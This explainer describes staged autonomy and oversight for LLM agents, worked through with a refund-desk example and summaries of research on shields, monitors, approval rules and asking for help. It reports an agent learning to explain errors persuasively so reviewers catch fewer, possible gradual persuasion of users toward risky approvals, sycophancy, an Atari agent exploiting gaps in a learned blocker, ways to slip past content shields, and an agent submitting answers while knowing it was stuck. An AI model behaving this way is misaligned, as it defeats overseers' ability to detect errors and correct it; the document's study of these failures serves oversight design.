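In the next stage the agent acts on real cases, but a person approves every action. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage computing clusters, has the reviewer see who made the request, the agent's reason, the exact action, and a preview of the changes. The approval covers only that action and expires, so an agent can't get permission for a $60 refund and use it for a $600 one. The shop saves little money at this stage because a person still reviews everything, but it begins to learn what customers do after the agent acts.

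Later, a person approves only risky actions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, gives three typical triggers for stopping to ask a person: sensitive data, an irreversible operation, and confidence below a threshold. Software can enforce a rule about payment data fairly easily. A confidence threshold helps only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong.

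Finally, the agent works independently, and people audit a sample of its work. The sample has to be random, because if the shop audits only the cases customers complain about, it will never find an undeserved refund.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), approaches the same progression through the role that remains for the user. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares both the planning and the work, and a consultant offers advice while the agent leads. An approver steps in when the agent gets stuck or wants to do something consequential. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency stop, but has no other control. The roles match the stages only roughly:

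| Stage | Nearest user role | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Operator | An operator gets help from the agent; an employee in shadow mode gets none |
| Approval of every action | Collaborator or consultant | These users also shape the plan; a reviewer may only allow, correct or reject |
| Approval of risky actions | Approver | Very little |
| Independent work with sampled audits | Observer | An auditor can also reverse a refund or put the task back under approval |

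Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. An agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy, however capable it is, and a fairly weak agent can run alone on simple, well-defined tasks. They think that at the highest level of autonomy, where the user only observes, the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. An auditor who can withdraw permission is therefore a meaningful improvement on that level.

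### Why permission belongs to a task

When most cases are simple, high overall accuracy can hide a high error rate on the difficult ones. Suppose the refund agent gets 99.5% of 900 simple requests right and 85% of 100 difficult ones. Its overall accuracy is 98%, but it gets 15% of the difficult requests wrong. If the reviewers' own error rate on those requests is close to zero, 15% is three times the error rate the shop can tolerate. Promoting the whole agent because of its overall accuracy would release the difficult requests from review too.

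The permitted error rate should also depend on whether the shop can undo a mistake. Dropping a review saves money when the agent's error rate exceeds a reviewer's by less than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If the agent compensates customers with store credit, the shop can cancel a wrong credit before the customer spends it, and a mistake might cost $10 on average. At $4 per review, the agent could then be wrong 40 percentage points more often than a reviewer. For an $80 mistake, the margin is 5 points. If an action could expose payment data at a cost of $1 million, the margin is four in a million. The shop could not confirm such a rate from its own logs in any reasonable time (a later section covers the statistics), so the agent should not be able to earn permission to take that action without review.

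*Containing the Autonomous Operator* turns this into a table of permissions that gives the same agent several levels of autonomy at once. The agent may read data freely in every environment. It may make changes freely in development, where programmers try things out, but it must notify someone of changes in staging, where software is tested a final time before release, and it needs approval for changes to the live system. Deletions need approval even in development and are forbidden in the live system.

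If people had to approve only irreversible actions, they might have very little to approve, though this depends on the agent's work. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its Claude model to classify actions by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But almost half of the sampled actions were in software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version of a file. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which a shop's refund desk sends in nearly every case. The shop therefore has to consider how much harm an action could do as well as whether anyone can reverse it.

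### The Digital Apprentice

Many frameworks describe stages of autonomy but don't specify when an agent should move between them. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes rules for this. Its agent has a separate autonomy tier for each skill, so it could handle late parcels alone while a person still approves everything it does about disputed deliveries.

Each skill begins in an observe-only tier, where the agent studies how people do the work and produces nothing. After a set number of sessions, a person can authorise a sandbox tier, where the agent writes isolated drafts and a supervisor reviews all of them. In the draft tier, the agent produces outputs for real use, and a person approves each one before it has any outside effect. In the autonomous tier, the agent works under continuous monitoring and a person intervenes only in exceptional cases. No tier requires approval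 for risky actions alone, though an operator could get much the same effect by defining skills narrowly.

The rules for promotion use the correction rate, which is the share of outputs in a window *W* of *N* consecutive outputs that a person had to correct:

ρ(*W*) = corrected outputs in *W* / all outputs in *W*

To move a skill from the sandbox tier to the draft tier, or from there to the autonomous tier, the current window *W*<sub>t</sub> must meet two conditions:

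ρ(*W*<sub>t</sub>) < ρ(*W*<sub>t−3</sub>) and ρ(*W*<sub>t</sub>) ≤ τ<sub>corr</sub>

The correction rate must be lower than it was three windows earlier and must not exceed a fixed ceiling, τ<sub>corr</sub>. The comparison with the earlier window is meant to distinguish real improvement from normal variation. If the operator has a validated quality scorer (a program or model that grades outputs), a set proportion of outputs in the window must reach a set grade. A person must then record an authorisation, so the agent cannot promote itself.

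The system demotes a skill automatically when the correction rate rises above a second threshold, or when the agent's inputs look too different from those it has handled before. To regain the tier, the skill has to meet all the conditions for promotion again, and a person has to authorise it again. This asymmetry is sensible because a mistaken demotion costs the shop $4 in review time per case, while a mistaken promotion can cost it $80 per error.

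An agent that needed no corrections in any of its first four windows would fail the improvement condition, since its correction rate could not fall below zero. An agent with a steady rate of 1% would pass or fail largely by chance. The ceiling already excludes bad agents, so an operator could reasonably drop the improvement condition or require only that the rate has not clearly risen. Weber and Taneja fix the comparison at three windows but give no value for the window size, the ceiling or the demotion threshold.

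The drift checks look for changes that a single score would miss. The scorer grades each output on six qualities, such as whether it relies on approved sources, gives a realistic next step and stays within safe bounds. If any of these scores or their average falls below its threshold, the system flags a problem and can switch to another way of generating answers. The operator must then find the cause. If the agent got worse, the system should return to an earlier version and increase review. If the professional it learned from now works differently, the agent needs new examples. If the grading criteria changed, the operator must rescore the old results before comparing them with new ones.

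Weber and Taneja proposed the promotion and demotion scheme but did not test it. They ran a small pilot of the scoring and switching, with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and one language model grading the answers of another. The average grade was 0.717 when the agent only searched a collection of professional material, and 0.957 after a structured process had turned that material into guidance. When the topic shifted, the average fell only to 0.930, but the grade for a realistic next step fell to 0.770. Switching methods raised that grade to 0.905.

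The pilot therefore gives some support for scoring qualities separately. But in some conditions the grading model also chose among candidate answers, which inflates the average just as picking the best of 20 sandbox strategies does. The reported figures predate any human check and have no confidence intervals. No skill moved up or down a tier during the pilot.

### A promotion and a demotion at the refund desk

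The shop could apply a version of these rules to late-parcel refunds between $50 and $100, which currently need approval every time. It would set the window at 200 cases, the ceiling for corrections at 3%, and the demotion threshold at 6%. It would also require 95% of the outputs to score at least 0.8 on a checklist covering the order number, the tracking record and the amount.

With 100 such refunds a day, each window takes two days. Reviewers correct 18 cases in the first window, then 13, 9 and 5. By the end of the eighth day the correction rate has fallen from 9% to 2.5%, which is below both the ceiling and the rate three windows earlier, and 193 of the last 200 outputs (96.5%) pass the checklist. The manager reads a sample of the cases and signs an authorisation. It covers late parcels up to $100 and nothing else. (Whether 200 cases are enough to rely on is another matter, which a later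 section takes up.)

The agent now decides these refunds alone, and staff audit a random 20 a day. This saves the shop 80 reviews, or $320, a day. Some weeks later, the courier starts marking parcels as delivered when they reach a pick-up point, even if the customer can't collect them for several days. The agent treats these parcels as if the customer had received them and refuses refunds that it should grant. Its error rate rises from 2% to 20%.

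The auditors now find about four errors a day. The correction rate over the last 100 audited cases rises from about 2% to roughly 6% after one day and about 9% after two, so the system puts late-parcel refunds back under approval without waiting for the manager. The agent keeps its permissions for other tasks. By then it has made about 40 wrong decisions, which at $80 each cost $3,200, or ten days of savings. The shop can recover some of this by finding the customers it refused and paying them.

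The courier's change could have triggered an earlier return to approval, because the agent's record depended on what had changed. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate and that would lapse when its model, tools or surroundings change. The shop could adopt a similar rule and return a task to approval whenever a connected system changes or a new model arrives, even if no errors have appeared. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) also ties reduced intervention to escalation policies, which are rules set in advance for handing cases to people.

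Some failures should prompt action the first time they happen. If the agent exposes one payment record, the shop should suspend every task that gives it access to such records, even though one error in thousands of cases barely changes the error rate.

### How corrections become training data

Each correction also gives the agent an example to learn from. Suppose the agent proposes refusing a refund because the tracking page reads "delivered", and the reviewer changes the refusal to a refund because the parcel is at a pick-up point. The software can store the customer's request *x* with the reviewer's version *y*<sup>+</sup> and the agent's rejected version *y*<sup>−</sup>. Researchers call this a preference pair.

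Weber and Taneja use such pairs at two speeds. At first the agent retrieves relevant corrections from memory when a similar case comes up, which can change its behaviour within hours and leaves the model untouched. Once enough pairs have accumulated, the operator can use them to train the weights. One common method is direct preference optimisation, which minimises this loss for each pair:

−log σ( β [ log π(*y*<sup>+</sup>|*x*)/π<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sup>+</sup>|*x*) − log π(*y*<sup>−</sup>|*x*)/π<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sup>−</sup>|*x*) ] )

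Here π is the model in training, π<sub>0</sub> is the model before training, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as training makes the model more likely to produce the reviewer's version and less likely to produce the rejected one. The constant β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. Weber and Taneja weight human corrections at 1 and comparisons made only by an automatic scorer at 0.2 to 0.5.

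*Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a similar process for customer support. Its system shows an employee two suggested replies. While serving the customer, the employee marks the better one, records whether they used it, judges whether the system looked up relevant information, and adds any information that was missing. A human expert and a language model check these notes for conflicts before they are used for training. Recording missing information is useful because many bad replies come from a missing fact. If the agent has never seen the courier's pick-up rules, the shop should add them to its reference material, because training it to write better refusals would not help.

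This supply of examples shrinks as oversight loosens. Staff produce 100 checked examples a day while they approve every late-parcel refund, but only 20 after the promotion. If they reviewed only the risky cases, the agent would be corrected only on those and could slowly get worse at the rest. Random audits therefore also keep the training data representative of the agent's work.

### Learning to please the reviewer

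In this arrangement the same reviewers train the agent and decide whether to promote it. An agent that learns from their reactions may learn to avoid corrections without learning to handle refunds well.

The correction rate is roughly the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers catch. If the agent is wrong on 10% of disputed deliveries and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, the correction rate is 6%. If the agent halves its errors, the rate falls to 3% and the shop promotes it. But the rate also falls to 3% if the agent makes as many errors as before and explains them more persuasively, so that reviewers catch only 30%. The shop would then promote an agent that is still wrong 10% of the time, and cut back the reviews that might have revealed this.

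This can happen without the agent intending to deceive, because training reinforces whatever draws fewer corrections. Cursor's coding model learned in live use to ask needless questions when an edit was risky, and user ratings helped make GPT-4o too eager to please. Feng, McDonald and Zhang also raise the possibility that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could deliberately and gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

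Reviewers may also catch fewer errors for reasons unrelated to the agent's performance. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI systems weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Weber and Taneja concede that a low correction rate can mean either a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully.

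Their remedy is to plant errors from time to time and measure what share the reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 30% of the planted errors and correct 3% of the agent's cases, the agent's true error rate is about 10%. This estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the agent's own. If they are too obvious and reviewers catch 90% of them, the shop will put the agent's error rate at 3.3% and loosen oversight. The best errors to plant are the agent's own past mistakes that reviewers approved and that were discovered later.

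Supporters can also reply that the shop doesn't have to rely on reviewers' opinions alone. The courier's records show when a late parcel was delivered, and a well-written explanation can't change that date. The shop could check a sample of decisions against such records a month later and make promotion depend on the results. It could also use auditors whose verdicts never enter the training data, so the agent can't learn what satisfies them. Once developers notice this kind of behaviour, they can correct it, as Cursor did with the needless questions.

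I think this reply largely succeeds for late parcels, but it is weaker for decisions that can never be checked against later records, such as refusing a goodwill payment to an angry customer. The shop has only people's judgement to go by for these decisions, so it would be wise to keep a person approving them even after a long run without corrections.

### How people loosen oversight in practice

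Anthropic has measured how people change their supervision of Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can switch to approving everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

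Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, because someone who approves every action has little reason to interrupt. Anthropic's own employees loosened their oversight while results were improving. The company found that between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

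But the figures do not show that the agent had earned the extra trust. Users had no rule for when to give the agent more autonomy, and Anthropic did not measure how many errors went unnoticed in automatically approved sessions. People who found the agent unreliable may have quit long before their 750th session, leaving the more satisfied users in the experienced group. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would require more interruptions, and that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing a default setting they never liked.

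Users don't always interrupt an agent to correct it. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they had all the help they needed. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they step in with context or a correction in about 3% of turns, but nobody knows in how many turns they should have done so.

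Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. The drop is understandable, because approving every step becomes impractical as a task grows longer. But it is roughly the opposite of focusing review where errors are most likely, unless these customers check the finished work in ways that Anthropic can't see.

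A later study offers some evidence that people who delegate more also get better results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to rate each user's expertise in the task at hand. Each instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, and each instruction from an expert led to about twelve. Success was verified, by evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions for users rated intermediate or higher. The gap remained when Anthropic compared work of similar kind and value.

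This study measures expertise by task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. The earlier study counted sessions, and someone with 750 sessions may be approving everything automatically in a language they can barely read. Anthropic also could not observe whether anyone later used the code. Software is unusually easy to check, because people can run and test it before release. To find out whether users' trust is deserved, Anthropic or an outside researcher would have to audit a random sample of automatically approved sessions and compare the errors that new and experienced users let through on similar tasks.

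## The case for hard limits and asking for help during live learning

An audit finds errors after they have happened, which is too late if a payment record has been exposed. The shop could make that failure impossible before the agent starts work, then let it learn from real refunds from its first day. The payment provider can keep the card numbers and give the agent only a reference code for each order, so the agent has no card numbers to leak. Software outside the agent can refuse any refund above $100, and all refunds once the day's total reaches $5,000. Within these hard limits, the agent decides the cases it understands and passes the rest to an employee.

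Supporters can point out that the refund cap limits the damage to $5,000 a day, however badly the agent learns. The cap works without any evidence about the agent, whereas a good track record can't offer the same assurance about rare failures. The agent also learns from real customers' reactions, which a sandbox can't supply. And employees spend their time on cases that are new to the agent, so their workload should fall as it learns, without a manager having to decide on each promotion.

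To get these benefits, the shop has to know in advance which actions are dangerous, and the agent has to recognise when it needs help.

### Why a limit on average cost is not enough

Researchers often describe safe learning as a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a model of a task as a series of states. In each state the agent takes an action, receives a reward *r*, and moves to a new state with some probability. The constrained version gives each action a cost *c* as well, and looks for the policy π that does the following:

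maximise E<sub>π</sub>[Σ *r*<sub>t</sub>] subject to E<sub>π</sub>[Σ *c*<sub>t</sub>] ≤ *d*

E<sub>π</sub> is the average over many runs of the policy, and *d* is the highest average cost the designer will accept.

OpenAI argued for this approach when it released Safety Gym, using the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, the car can earn more by driving recklessly. In the constrained version, the developer chooses an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate. A common method maximises reward − λ(cost − *d*), where λ is the fine and *d* is the limit on cost. The algorithm increases λ while the cost is above *d* and reduces it when the cost is below *d*.

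This works well for frequent, moderate harms such as wrong refunds, but a limit on average cost can still allow rare disasters. Suppose the shop sets *d* at $1 per request. One agent gets 0.5% of requests wrong, at $80 each, and exposes payment data once in two million requests, at $1 million each. Its average cost is $0.40 + $0.50 = $0.90, so it meets the limit. A second agent never exposes any data but gets 1.5% of requests wrong. Its average cost is $1.20, which exceeds the limit, even though the shop should prefer this agent.

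The disaster may also never appear in the algorithm's data. At 1,000 requests a day, the first agent exposes data about once every five and a half years. Until then its measured cost is $0.40, so the algorithm does not raise the fine.

The limit also often applies only to the policy that training produces. Suppose the shop accepts an error rate of 1%, and the agent's error rate falls steadily from 10% to 1% over 30 days. The agent makes about 1,650 wrong decisions that month, when a 1% rate would have allowed 300, but the final policy still satisfies the constraint. OpenAI therefore proposed comparing algorithms on their average cost throughout training as well as on the final result.

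In theory, setting *d* to zero prevents the failure, because costs can't be negative and so an average of zero means it never happens. But an agent that learns by trial and error finds out which actions have a cost by taking them. Some algorithms satisfy constraints that they don't know at the start. According to Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the most relevant ones need an initial policy that is safe with some margin, periodic resets, and the ability to observe the safety cost of their actions. The shop might have a safe enough initial policy, but it can't return its customers to an earlier state.

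Roboticists faced this difficulty early, because a bad move can damage a robot's surroundings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) describes robots that record the states from which they have already completed a task. They may explore outside this safe set as long as they can approximately maintain the ability to return to it. A second method estimates how likely the robot is to do something unsafe, and switches to a recovery manoeuvre when the risk gets too high. The strong theoretical guarantees for the first method assume known dynamics, meaning that the designer knows how each action changes the robot's state, apart from random variation, and nobody has an equivalent model for a refund desk's customers.

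### Checking each action before it runs

The shop can still forbid particular actions by using a shield, a program between the agent and its tools that checks each action before it runs. The shield lets allowed actions through and replaces any others with a safe action, such as doing nothing or calling an employee. The agent can keep learning while the shield is in place.

All of this depends on the shield correctly modelling which actions are dangerous. A rule that blocks any message containing a 16-digit number will stop the simplest leak of card data, but not a screenshot of the number or a message that splits it in two. Some dangers also develop over several steps. Copying payment records to a shared folder may be harmless on its own, but if the folder synchronises with the courier's computers every hour, a shield that checks only outgoing messages acts too late. Removing the agent's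 access to the records avoids these problems, so it is preferable wherever the agent can do its job without them.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small programming language for writing the rules of such a shield for LLM agents. Each rule names an event, the conditions to check, and a response. In the paper's example, the software pauses a bank transfer and asks the user to confirm it unless the recipient is a verified family member. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action, or have the model reconsider. The shop could write a rule that blocks any message about an order unless it is going to the customer's own address.

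The rules were tested in three settings, including household robotics and driving. A robot agent received dangerous household instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop. It carried out as many as 79% of the instructions in one category of hazard without the rules, but none in any of the ten categories with them. Its success rate on safe tasks fell modestly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight traffic scenarios, a self-driving system with the rules obeyed the law on every run. The checks added only milliseconds of running time.

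The third setting is closer to office work. Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions of 25 types, and it tried to run code in response to 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs and let 89 through, but 58 of those 89 belonged to two types where the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. Excluding those 58, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. Most of the remaining misses were of one type, code that can leak secrets indirectly, for example through how long it takes to run. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and found that about one in six were harmless.

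These results are good, but Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from detailed descriptions of the risks in the tests. The results show that software can reliably enforce a rule once somebody has thought of it. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules using some examples, they caught 87% of the risky code but only 71% of the household hazards. Without examples, its rules prevented violations in five of the eight traffic scenarios. A shop would have a similar problem with any danger it had not yet seen described. The agents in these tests also weren't learning from reward, so they couldn't discover gaps in the rules through practice.

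### Trial without Error

An older experiment did give an agent that opportunity. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a checker could learn what to block by watching a person, and then protect an agent that was still learning. Their agents played Atari video games and were far simpler than today's LLM agents.

In each game, the researchers defined one outcome as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person blocked the action, substituted a safe one, and gave the agent a penalty. The software recorded each decision to block or allow. A classifier called the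 Blocker then learned to imitate those decisions and took over for the next 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed. The researchers set it to block in doubtful cases, since an unnecessary block does little harm.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without any catastrophes, while agents without oversight had more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents with other designs, including one the researchers had previously trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

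The researchers also tried penalizing catastrophic actions heavily without blocking them. This agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one without oversight, but it never stopped causing them. In Pong, the reason was catastrophic forgetting. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it had no fresh experience of the penalty, so its estimate of the danger faded until it entered the zone again. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The catastrophe rate fell to zero only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent's choices deterministic. A refund agent that keeps learning may likewise return to an action it once learned to avoid, so its shield should stay in place however long its clean record is.

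In Road Runner, the agent could earn more points by dying at a precise moment and repeating part of the first level than by playing the second. The first version of the Blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen until its pursuer killed it there. That position looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in their 20,000 training examples, which reduced the rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 deaths per frame. The agent still died occasionally, at one-fiftieth of the rate without oversight.

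The agent was able to defeat the Blocker without understanding it, because it tried many actions and reward reinforced whichever ones got through. Any agent that learns behind an imperfect shield searches for holes in this way, and the more reward a forbidden action brings, the more strongly training will reinforce the use of each hole the agent finds.

Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human labour their method takes:

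*C* = *t* × ρ × *N*

Here *t* is the time a person needs per observation, *N* is the number of catastrophic actions the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic action. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 examples and 166 observations, which comes to about four hours. It took only that long because the Pong agent was new and often attempted catastrophic actions. If it had already learned to avoid most of them, ρ would have been about 100,000 and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the estimate was at least a year.

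The same formula gives a discouraging result for refunds. If the agent attempts to expose a payment record once in 10,000 conversations, and an employee needs 30 seconds to check each conversation, then collecting 120 examples takes 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. A safer agent would take even longer, because it would make fewer such attempts. Saunders and colleagues suggest training an agent in simulation to look for catastrophes, which would produce examples much faster. A checker built on a modern language model should also need fewer examples, because it can already recognize payment data fairly well. Commercial coding agents now use learned monitors of this kind, which a later section examines.

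Their catastrophes were all "locally avoidable", meaning that the person could prevent them at the last moment. A leaked card number fits this definition because an employee can stop the message just before it goes out, but the definition doesn't cover a generous refund policy that slowly attracts dishonest customers.

### An agent that assumes the worst

Watching everything is expensive, so it would help if the agent called a person only when it needed one. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, worked out how an ideal agent could do this. Their agent considers many models of how the world might work, gives each a probability, and updates these as evidence comes in. It ranks the models by probability and takes them from the top until together they cover more than a chosen share β of its belief. Then it picks the policy with the best worst case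 among those models:

π<sup>β</sup> = argmax<sub>π</sub> min<sub>ν</sub> *V*<sub>ν</sub><sup>π</sup>

*V*<sub>ν</sub><sup>π</sup> is the long-run reward of policy π if model ν is true.

Suppose the refund agent has three models of what happens if it attaches the full order record to its replies. It assigns 90% probability to the model in which customers are satisfied sooner, 9% to the one in which nothing changes, and 1% to the one in which the record exposes payment data and the agent never earns reward again. With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the first two models and attaches the record. With β = 0.995, it must also consider the third, so it leaves the record out.

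Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor who can choose actions for it. At each step, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would collect. If that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose. It also lets the mentor choose if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

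Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. Nobody has to schedule this decline, because the agent's leading models predict the consequences of its policy more accurately as it gathers experience, and its worst-case estimate rises towards the true value. The mentor then has less to add, so the agent meets the condition for asking less often.

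They also prove a safety result for any event *E* that has never happened, within a chosen class of computational complexity. The probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time by its own action is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (*k* · *w*)

where *w* is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true model of the world. The proof compares this model with a twin in which everything is the same until *E* happens, and all later rewards are zero. The constant *k* is the twin's initial probability divided by *w*. Until *E* happens, both models make the same predictions, so no evidence can count against the twin alone. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps taking the twin into account, and in the twin's world causing *E* is worthless. The designers don't have to list the disasters or even be able to describe them, which is a large advantage over a shield.

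But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If *w* is 1% and *k* is 0.1%, keeping the risk below 1% requires β = 0.9999999. Letting the mentor make all the decisions at first would help, because the agent would then start with more confidence in the true model. The proofs also assume that the true world and the true mentor are among the agent's models, and they do not establish how many days the learning takes. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models.

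### Asking about unfamiliar cases

Plaut and colleagues avoid reasoning about whole worlds. In their setting, the agent receives an input *x*<sub>t</sub> in each of *T* rounds and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action. The payoff μ<sub>t</sub> is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. Small risks lower a product much more than they lower an average. If each request carries a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through a year of 365,000 requests without one is only 69%.

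The agent never observes the payoffs, since a real shop sees only whether a disaster happened and not how close it came. It learns from the mentor's answers alone. To carry an answer over to new cases, it relies on an assumption called local generalization:

|μ<sub>t</sub>(*x*, π<sup>m</sup>(*x*)) − μ<sub>t</sub>(*x*, π<sup>m</sup>(*x*′))| ≤ *L* · ‖*x* − *x*′‖

π<sup>m</sup> is the mentor's policy. If the agent uses the mentor's answer for case *x*′ in case *x*, the added risk is at most a constant *L* times the distance between the cases. For example, if an employee approved a $70 refund for a parcel six days late, then approving $72 for a similar parcel should be nearly as safe.

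This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even with a perfect mentor. They divide the possible inputs into many narrow bands, where the right action in one band gives no information about the right action in the next. There are more bands than questions, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and over enough rounds a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

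The mentor's policy therefore also has to belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. The formal conditions use the VC and Littlestone dimensions, two standard measures of how complicated a pattern of answers a class can produce. (With the first, the inputs also must not concentrate too heavily on particular cases.) Under these conditions their algorithm works as follows:

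1. It gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers.
2. In a small random share of rounds, it asks the mentor whatever the case looks like.
3. In the other rounds, it picks a policy according to the weights. If the mentor has already recommended the same action in a sufficiently similar case, it acts, and otherwise it asks.

As *T* grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help goes to zero. Each answer also applies to similar cases, so unfamiliar cases become rarer. If the shop adds a new product line, the agent starts asking more often without anyone reducing its permissions. A system that grants permissions based on track record would have to detect the change before it could restrict the agent.

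How quickly the requests fade depends heavily on how many features describe a case. With *n* features, the proven bound on the share of rounds with a request shrinks roughly as *T*<sup>−1/(4*n*+2)</sup>, where *T* is the number of rounds. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many rounds with one feature and 2<sup>42</sup>, or about four trillion, times as many with ten. These are worst-case bounds and a real agent may do much better, but the proof doesn't guarantee that requests at a busy refund desk will become noticeably rarer during the desk's lifetime.

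*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, extends the approach to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent. Plaut and colleagues prove that the average reward shortfall per round and the share of rounds with requests for help both go to zero over time. They suggest this may be the first formal proof that an agent can become self-sufficient in such a world without resets.

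### A safe mentor and similar cases

Each guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so an agent that matches a careless mentor is no safer than that mentor. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

A good mentor may be a poor reviewer. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never take those actions themselves. An employee who would never think of sending payment files to a courier might still approve a ten-step plan that does so in step eight. In both theories the mentor chooses the action instead of approving one the agent has chosen. This is safer but takes more of the employee's time.

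The assumption about similar cases fails when a small difference matters a lot. Two requests to send a receipt may differ by only one letter in the email address, but one address belongs to the customer and the other to a fraudster. Most measures of text similarity would score these requests as almost identical. A hard limit that compares the address with the one on the order would catch the difference.

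The right answer can also change while the case looks the same. When the courier in the earlier example began marking parcels at pick-up points as "delivered", the agent saw a familiar status and would have had no reason to ask. The theory of Plaut and colleagues doesn't cover this situation because it assumes that the mentor's policy is fixed. The random questions in their algorithm would still eventually reveal the change, much as random audits do.

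### Do language-model agents know when to ask?

The agents in these proofs calculate their uncertainty from probabilities or distances. An LLM agent typically asks for help only when its model generates a question, and nothing guarantees it will ask when it should.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this on 300 programming and database tasks. They hid three to five gaps in each task, such as a missing value, an ambiguous request or two contradictory instructions. For example, a question might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining quick. The agent had a tool for asking a simulated colleague, who answered only questions aimed at one of the gaps. On the database tasks, the results were as follows (a task counts as solved if one of three attempts succeeds):

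| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model asked about even half of the gaps, and the best solved only around one task in ten.

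The success rates make the agents look worse than they are, because a task fails if even one gap remains. An agent that finds each gap 80% of the time would find all four gaps in a task only 41% of the time. But the agents also find a low share of the gaps, and a refund agent that asks about 61% of the things it should ask about falls far short of the agent in the theory. The shop can't fix this by having the agent ask all its questions at the start. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to ask without first exploring the database, it found 11% of the gaps.

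When the GPT models failed, they mostly did not detect that anything was missing. Claude often did, but in 45% of one class of its failures it identified that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

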